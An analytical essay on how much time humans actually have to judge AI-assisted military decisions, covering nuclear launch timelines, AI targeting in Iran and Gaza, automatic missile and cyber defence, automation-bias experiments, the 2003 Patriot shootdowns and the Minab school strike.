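Governments and AI companies promise that a person will be involved without saying how long that person will have to think. A simple budget shows whether they can keep the promise. It starts with the time until action becomes useless, for example because the missile has landed or the launcher has driven away. The time needed to detect and identify the threat, to pass on messages and to carry out the order then has to come off:

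time to judge = time until action is useless − (sensing + transmission + execution)

Suppose a launcher will leave its hiding place in 60 minutes. If analysts need 20 minutes to identify it, messages take 5 and an aircraft needs 25 to get there, the commander has 10 minutes to decide. She can radio the crew, but she probably can't get a second drone over the town. If the other steps take more than 60 minutes, nobody can approve the action in time. Her side must then automate it, give it up, or find a way to reduce the harm from waiting.

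### Nuclear warning

A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, breaks down the half hour, assuming a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

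| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 4–9 | Staff alert the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
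| 17–22 | Staff verify and send the order, and crews unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The last American missile has to leave by minute 27. Sensing and alerting take 9 minutes and execution takes 10, which leaves 8 for the briefing and the decision. The briefing takes 1 minute, so the president has 7 minutes to decide whether to launch.

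For part of that time, the president has only satellite data. If the radars don't detect the missiles until minute 15, the president has two minutes left to weigh both sources. Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources, but in this timeline the most useful comparison comes near the end.

The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* accepts that the procedure leaves enough time "on paper". On Blair's timings, that is true of a 30-minute missile flight but not of a 15-minute one, because the required steps would take four minutes longer than the flight. Staff would hurry, and some missiles would launch earlier than others, but even the first launch takes five minutes from the order, so the briefing would use up the only minute left. NTI gives a much larger figure for the time left, 18 to 28 minutes, because it subtracts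 only the launch procedures and not the time needed for warning and briefing.

The deadline is partly a policy choice. It exists because an attack could destroy missiles in their silos and cut the president off from the forces. American submarines at sea might survive, and in Blair's timeline they don't begin firing until minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank, proposed a policy called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response. It argues that time pressure could make a president fail to answer a real attack or retaliate after a false alarm.

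In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advise against giving up prompt launch. They think an enemy is less likely to attack if it can't count on destroying American missiles on the ground. They point out that a president can always choose to wait, although waiting may leave the country in a worse position. Their preferred remedies are earlier signs of a coming attack, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications that are harder to destroy.

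Permission to wait does little to help a president who believes the missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes. The last of those remedies therefore matters most, because it makes waiting safer whether or not the country keeps the option of prompt launch. It could extend the time to decide from seven minutes to hours. Software that cut sensing and alerting from nine minutes to six would also help, and the president would get all three minutes saved because there is only one decision to make.

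### A thousand targets in a day

When commanders have many bombing targets to choose, the same staff must divide their time among all the decisions. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. They used Maven, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

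A day has 1,440 minutes. Suppose a "review line" is a team that checks one target at a time, around the clock.

| Period | Targets per day | Minutes per target, one line | Minutes per target, twenty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.44 | 28.8 |
| After three weeks | 300–500 | 2.9–4.8 | 58–96 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4.2 | 84 |

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many lines it had or how long they took, and the accounts below are informed opinions, not measurements. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified to members of Congress in September, said AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours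 to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

The best objection to the first row of the table is that planners probably prepared many of those targets before the war. Reviewers could then have spent hours on each one in January, and the officer who approved it on the day could reasonably have checked only that nothing had changed.

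It is less reassuring if the preparation was also fast. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks this time. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from at least 52 hours to 2.4 minutes. Sankar was promoting his own product, and other people may have reviewed the results afterwards. But if his figures are even roughly right, preparing the list involved almost no human checking, so any thorough checking had to happen at another stage.

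Approvals also go out of date, as the one for the workshop did between Monday and Wednesday. The strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the war, reportedly relied on old data. A target approved in January therefore needs a second check shortly before the attack, and on a day with 1,000 strikes, all of those checks have to fit into the same 1,440 minutes.

Many of these targets could also have waited. More than 1,450 of the 13,000 belonged to Iran's industrial base, according to the White House count. A mobile launcher may be gone within the hour, but a factory will still be there next week, so there is plenty of time to review it unless a commander has decided to bomb it today. There can be good reasons to hit everything at once, such as surprise or stopping the enemy from making more missiles, but commanders have to weigh them against the risk that the building is no longer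 used as a factory.

Armies also choose how many people to assign. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises 20 soldiers with Maven did work that took 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If an army kept all 2,000 and had them do nothing but review targets in three shifts, it would have about 16 hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. No army needs that much, but the calculation shows that the 1.44 minutes per target is not fixed.

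### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most detailed public account of very short reviews comes from the war in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers describe a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets, 37,000 of them at the program's peak. About two weeks into the war, the officers say, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the program's lists without examining the evidence behind them.

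One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. As a human, he said, he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He only had to check that the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. Someone still had to estimate how many civilians the bomb would kill.

The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It gave +972 Magazine a similar denial.

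The denial doesn't disprove the officers' account of what they actually did, because the directives only set out what analysts should do. The magazine also quotes a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants and ranks the results. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such system exists. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The existence of ranking software is fairly well supported, but the 20-second figure depends on the accounts of officers whom outsiders can't identify or question.

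If they are telling the truth, lack of time doesn't fully explain what happened. Checking fifty names at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes of an officer's day. Another officer explained more frankly that nobody wanted to "invest manpower and time" in checking junior militants. Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 154 officers working eight hours a day for 30 days. That would have been a serious burden during a war, and a proper check may take much longer than an hour. But the time available for these checks depended on the military's priorities, unlike the president's seven minutes.

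Extra time would also have achieved nothing without a better check. Confirming that a target was a man could not reveal that Lavender had confused a civilian man with a militant, whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. At the 10 per cent error rate the officers reported, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no link to Hamas, although nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. With a sample of 300, chance would move the 90 per cent accuracy figure by only about three points either way. A bigger problem is that officers reportedly lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. The sample couldn't show how accurate the program was at a lower threshold, where it began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

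### Missiles aimed at a ship or a base

Armed forces have long accepted automatic firing in defence against missiles, because there is often too little time for anyone to approve each shot. In an example with invented but plausible figures, a warship's radar first sees a low-flying missile 24 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 80 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, the warning takes 5 to reach the operator, and an interceptor takes 25 to launch and hit the missile at a safe distance. That leaves the operator 40 seconds to decide, or 10 seconds per missile if four arrive together. A single missile flying three times as fast would arrive in about 27 seconds, 13 fewer than those three steps take, and a ship that waited for her approval would be hit.

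Her captain can still make the decision hours earlier, when he has time to think. Before entering a dangerous strait, he has to settle three things:

- Zone: the system may fire only towards the hostile coast and only within 15 kilometres of the ship, with civilian air routes excluded.
- Target type: it may fire only at objects that fly low and fast and are heading for the ship.
- Duration: automatic mode stays on for the four hours of the passage and then switches off.

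The captain also decides who will watch the display and when that person must stop the system. The Department of Defense directive requires controls that show operators what the system is doing and which actions are theirs, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These controls and procedures matter more than an approval button, because the operator's job in automatic mode is to notice when the captain's assumptions no longer hold. If air traffic control sends an airliner through the strait, she needs to know at once and be able to switch the system off quickly.

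This arrangement works well when a few physical measurements separate threats from everything else, as with a missile attack on a warship, since few civilian objects fly straight towards a ship at wave height and 300 metres a second. It works less well against slow drones, which can resemble light aircraft, or against ballistic missiles in a sky full of friendly jets. American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. Requiring a person to approve each shot doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

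The same method is much riskier for attacks on buildings. The captain's judgement can last four hours because missiles will look the same throughout that time. But a workshop can fill with families in one morning and look no different from above. So commanders can safely decide in advance only for as long as the facts they relied on are likely to stay true.

### Cyberattacks

Software already carries out some responses to cyberattacks without asking anyone, such as quarantining suspicious files, blocking traffic from hostile addresses, locking accounts and disconnecting infected computers. Suppose a malicious program infects one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every minute. A technician who takes 15 minutes to answer the alert will find more than 32,000 infected, while software that disconnects the first computer within a minute will limit the infection to two at most.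 If the alarm is false, one employee loses an hour's work, and the technician can reconnect the computer afterwards.

AI is shortening these deadlines. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said that models can now find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves "at machine speed" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Defenders who keep a person in every step will lose more often as attackers get faster.

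American guidance has reserved the most serious decisions about attacking an intruder's own computers for people. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, leaked the next year, that required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths or serious damage to property. It allowed emergency action without that approval if there was no time to get it. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified policy that gave the Pentagon more freedom to act. No public American rule appears to list which cyber responses software may carry out alone.

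There are good reasons to keep people in charge of counterattacks. Intruders usually work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack might disable a hospital whose server they had hijacked. An enemy who knew about the automatic response could provoke it on purpose. The program used to strike back may also spread further than planned, or a rival government may treat the strike as an act of war. Counterattacks are rarely urgent, because disconnecting the infected machines has already limited the damage, and finding out who was responsible can take weeks.

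Location is an imperfect guide, however, because a hospital or an electricity company that disconnects its own control systems may hurt people more than the intruder would have. A better rule would let software act alone when the action is quick to undo and its worst effects are minor, and require a person's approval for everything else. Operators of power grids and hospitals should decide before an attack which systems the software must never switch off, because they will have no time to work it out during one.

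### Who gets the minutes AI saves

Supporters of military AI argue that it gives people more time to think, and in some cases it does. Brennan reports that an Air Force general credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings into cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery that much sooner can fly around it. Faster warnings don't increase the number of missile batteries the pilot faces, so the crew keeps the time saved.

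With target lists, though, commanders can use the saved time to attack more targets. A hypothetical team of ten analysts works 12-hour shifts. Each analyst needs 90 minutes to gather information on a target and 30 minutes to judge it, so the team handles 60 targets a day. New software then cuts the gathering to five minutes.

| Targets per day | Minutes to gather information | Minutes left to judge |
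|---|---|---|
| 60, before the software | 90 | 30 |
| 60, with the software | 5 | 115 |
| 205, with the software | 5 | 30 |
| 600, with the software | 5 | 7 |

At 60 targets a day, the analysts have almost four times as long to think about each target as they did before, but above about 205 a day they have less time than before. If the software is wrong about one target in twenty, a list of 600 will also contain 30 mistakes, compared with 3 in a list of 60, and the analysts will have seven minutes to find each one.

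Recent wars, from what is known, look more like the bottom row. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign in Iran, said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that Maven can review the damage after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. By July, according to sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In Gaza, the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name said that when targets ran out, his superiors shouted for more.

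Using the time saved to carry out more strikes isn't always wrong, because strikes can save lives if they destroy launchers before they fire. But there is little evidence that faster targeting protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that military AI reduced harm in early American experiments in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, although that doesn't show that the software caused it, and Maven has changed a great deal since.

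Some of the saved effort could go into checking. After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This is sensible, provided somebody has time to deal with the doubts this raises. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. The Pentagon has also been losing staff who might ask for them. Military Times reports that in May the Pentagon's inspector general found that staff working on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, and that funding for their data system had ended.

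Commanders who want the extra time to go to review have to limit the number of targets first. Twenty review lines working around the clock, at two hours per target, can review 240 targets a day, about a quarter of what American forces struck on the first day in Iran. Commanders could make exceptions for launchers about to fire and leave factories until the next day.

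## When the person trusts the machine too much or too little

A reviewer who has two hours to check each target may still approve one in ten seconds because the software has been right all week. Another may reject correctly identified targets because she doesn't believe a computer can recognise a launcher. Psychologists have studied both faults for decades, mostly in aviation. Their results give some idea of how useful a human check is, though they can't predict how a particular officer will behave.

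### Wrong advice, missing warnings and good advice refused

A person makes an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Suppose the software in the workshop strike had labelled two timber lorries as launcher transporters. An analyst would make this error if she confirmed the label even though planks were sticking out from under the tarpaulin.

An error of omission means missing something because the machine didn't flag it. The aircrew would make one if they ignored the washing line because their display showed no warning about civilians. These errors are harder to trace afterwards, because the army's records contain no wrong recommendation that somebody should have stopped.

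People follow wrong advice in at least three ways. Some don't look at the other evidence, and some look at it and explain it away. Others look at it but fail to register it, like a driver who checks the road and still pulls out in front of a cyclist. More time should help the first group, but it may do little for the third.

People also tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare. If software is wrong about one target in a hundred, an analyst who reviews 50 a day will meet an error every two days on average. If it is wrong about one in a thousand, she will meet one about every four working weeks, and every check in between will find nothing wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of better software may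 therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew overruled it. Training that only taught crews to doubt their computers would have made that mistake more likely.

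### A thousand recommendations

Three numbers describe how well a review works. The error share, *p*, is the proportion of recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the proportion of wrong ones that the reviewer stops. The wrongful rejection rate, *r*, is the proportion of correct ones that she also stops. As shares of all recommendations:

wrong actions passed = *p*(1 − *d*)

correct actions lost = (1 − *p*)*r*

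The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 per cent are wrong. That is the error rate Israeli officers reported for Lavender. The other figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones passed | Correct ones lost | Right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Attentive (*d* = 70%, *r* = 5%) | 30 | 45 | 925 |
| Inattentive (*d* = 20%, *r* = 5%) | 80 | 45 | 875 |
| Suspicious (*d* = 90%, *r* = 40%) | 10 | 360 | 630 |

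The inattentive reviewer gets fewer decisions right than the software would alone, because she stops 20 bad strikes and 45 good ones. A reviewer who rejects good strikes at this rate has to catch more than 45 per cent of the errors to improve on the software. The suspicious reviewer lets through the fewest bad strikes, but an army that lost 360 good targets out of 900 would probably stop listening to her.

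Counting right outcomes treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept. A wrong strike may kill a family, while rejecting a correct target may only delay the strike until somebody finds better pictures, though a launcher that survives may fire that night. Leaving aside the time and staff it takes, review is worth having if a wrong strike is more than (1 − *p*)*r* / *pd* times as bad as a lost correct one. That threshold is about 0.6 for the attentive reviewer, so she is useful even if the two mistakes are equally bad. It is 2.25 for the inattentive reviewer, so he is useful only if a wrong strike is more than 2.25 times as bad.

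An army can count how many recommendations its reviewers reject, but that count doesn't measure *d*. A reviewer who rejected 5 per cent of the list at random would appear to be checking it, but would block five wrong strikes and 45 good ones, and the approved list would still be 10 per cent wrong. The formula also leaves out errors of omission, because it covers only what the machine recommended.

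### Students, pilots and cadets

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments. They had 80 American undergraduates use a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

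In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka found that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though a gauge on the same screen was always right, and only one student resisted all six. On average, they guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the actual figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

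Yet the students with the aid did better overall, getting 88.7 of 100 events right, against 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If each mistake on those 12 events had done more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, they would have been better off without the aid.

These were students using a joystick, with very little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which pilots did no better. During simulated flights, the cockpit alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

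Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their overreliance on automation. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but a commander can't easily order people to feel that way. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so an officer who tells an inquiry that she checked the video may be honestly mistaken.

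Adding a second person didn't help either, at least among students. Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other work might have caught more. But an army that adds a second signature to each strike shouldn't assume this doubles its chance of finding a mistake. Displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction also didn't help, although teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the first kind.

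Professionals can also gain a lot from a machine they sometimes trust too much. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which would be fewer than two readings in a hundred.

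Evidence about military decisions is more limited. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, 20 per cent of those who knew least about AI changed their answer, compared with 25 per cent of those who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent of those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

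That may be true, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so the experiment is better evidence about who listens to AI than about who trusts it too much. The participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin. They had good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser they were told had been extensively tested.

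Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two.

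This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, the two surveys took place three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also judging pictures of aircraft for a small amount of course credit.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion by including people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The advice was correct in roughly half the trials, so otherwise the cadets would have refused good advice almost nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, because they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help. The result therefore can't supply a value for *r*.

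Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If so, confident claims that serving officers trust targeting software too much or too little rely heavily on evidence from people in other jobs.

### Patriot in 2003

American Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But they also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend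 or foe system failed* (2004).

In a third incident, the pilot of an American fighter mistook a Patriot radar for part of an enemy missile system and bombed it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

Several safeguards had failed together. Batteries were supposed to recognise friendly aircraft by sending a coded signal and waiting for the right reply, but this system performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone", in the panel's words. The software ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust it. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but this one had nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

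This imbalance makes even very good software unreliable. Suppose it recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so 31 per cent of its missile warnings would be wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, less than half a per cent would be wrong. The error share *p* depends on the war as well as the software, so an operator who trusts the machine for good reasons in one war may trust it far too much in the next. By the panel's figures, two of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged in Iraq, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

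Hawley's *Patriot Wars* attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so gullible operators alone don't explain them. Even a sceptical operator who held fire would have been guessing, because she would have had about a minute to decide, no reliable reply from the aircraft and perhaps no other radar to consult.

The panel called for more operator control over the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the identification system and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the army's internal effort to make operators more vigilant. The Pentagon was already planning to move Patriot gradually to a newer design with more radars and better links to other air defences. Patriot still has its auto-fire mode. The panel's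 full report is classified, and its public summary came out too early to show whether the changes worked.

Giving operators more control also increases the risk that they let a real missile through. If they wrongly held fire on 5 per cent of real missiles, the chance of missing at least one of nine would be 1 − 0.95^9, or 37 per cent. Commanders in 2003 feared that those missiles might carry chemical weapons. The panel's advice was right when many friendly aircraft were flying, but a crew facing a massed attack might reasonably prefer the old settings.

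### When the machine does better alone

The inattentive reviewer in the table made the results worse, and experiments suggest this is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better.

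Most of that research used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The 0.35 figure comes from just 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

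Neither result transfers directly to war. The experiments vary widely, and the newer analysis drew its first papers largely from fields such as education, medicine and software engineering. The comparison is also strict, because researchers learn which of the two did better only after the experiment, while a commander has to choose beforehand. But the commander can't dismiss the finding, because an army that buys good targeting software may end up in the situation where people make the software perform worse.

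ChinaTalk asked its guests what happens when AI outperforms people in areas where governments have insisted on a human in the loop. Suppose testing shows that a program makes mistakes on 1 per cent of targets, and that its results get worse when an officer reviews them. The hope that she will catch mistakes is then not a good enough reason to keep her in the loop.

The simplest answer is to remove the person from individual decisions, as armed forces already do in automatic missile defence. This makes sense only where conditions resemble those in the tests.

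Another answer is that some mistakes matter much more than others. If 1 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the attentive reviewer stops seven of the ten bad strikes but also blocks about 50 good ones. She is worth keeping if a bad strike is more than about seven times as bad as a blocked good one. The inattentive reviewer is worth keeping only if it is more than about 25 times as bad. Even the higher ratio may be reasonable for a factory that will still be there tomorrow, because a bad strike could kill thirty people and blocking a good one delays the attack by a day. That ratio would be much harder to accept for launchers that are about to fire.

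She could also check only the cases to which the software gives low scores. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations have low scores and contain six of the ten errors. With the same detection and rejection rates as before, the attentive reviewer would stop about four bad strikes and lose about five good ones, and she would have ten times as long for each case. That is much better than losing 50 good strikes to stop seven bad ones. But nobody would check the four errors with high scores, and the workshop, which scored 87, might never have reached her.

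It would be better to give her work that the software isn't doing. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In the workshop strike, the program could search Monday's video for launchers while an officer found out what the crew could see on Wednesday. She wouldn't need to be better than the program at recognising trucks, because she would be looking for information that isn't in Monday's video.

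Even when a program scores very well on a test, people still have to judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive and whether the test still applies. For example, software tested against a heavy missile attack could have scored very well and still been dangerous over Iraq in 2003.

These answers justify keeping people involved, but mostly not to give a second opinion on the same information. If an officer sees only what the software has already examined, and the software is better at examining it, requiring her approval probably makes the results worse.

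## When the person is poorly informed

A commander who is rested, sceptical and free to refuse a strike can still order a bad one, because other people and programs choose what she sees. An analyst picks the pictures for the file. Software merges several reports into one symbol on a map, or cuts forty pages to a paragraph. Some things have to be left out because nobody could read everything, but the commander can't tell from what remains whether the missing part would have changed her mind. In 2026, American officers working from information filtered like this approved a strike on a school and nearly boarded a Chinese ship to seize nuclear components it wasn't carrying.

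### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war in Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Teachers had just called parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. In April the county prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 dead. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, but 168 is probably the reported total rather than the number of children.

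The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March an official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the country at fault (Michigan Public, 2026), but in June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon does not appear to have published its investigation. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

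The history of the site is well established, because anyone can check it in commercial satellite images. In 2013 the building was part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Three years later a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation. What happened inside the American targeting process is known mainly from unnamed officials, who describe five steps:

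1. *The entry.* The main target database still listed the building as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times, this database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff to type in changes. Its replacement is years late.
2. *The note.* In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a different tool, which had no link to the target database.
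3. *The warnings.* The software for preparing targets repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to two sources in the CNN text carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. The New Arab, retelling the same report, counts three.
4. *The reviews.* Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. It is unclear whether Central Command also used an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site, and no rule required one to.
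5. *The approval.* Officers approved the target as a military facility. Admiral Cooper has said that people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

Several news organisations have reported the first two steps, although they may have spoken to some of the same officials. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an official with knowledge of the inquiry says that an analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets didn't know. The third step depends on far fewer sources.

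The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the playground markings, which were visible in 2018, eight years before the strike. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed a school and nobody recognised it. Newer pictures would solve the first problem, but probably not the second.

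The military also keeps a "no-strike list" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites, which might have saved the school. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office. An officer who checked the target database against the list might have found no conflict, because both were out of date.

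If CNN's sources are right, commanders didn't know the building was a school, but they knew some of their information was old. Such a warning is easy to dismiss if hundreds of targets carry it, because it doesn't show which one is a school. Still, commanders could have rechecked the targets closest to homes first, or postponed strikes on those with the oldest pictures. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a conviction requires. Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. Without such procedures, an analyst who notices a school may have no way to get it off the list.

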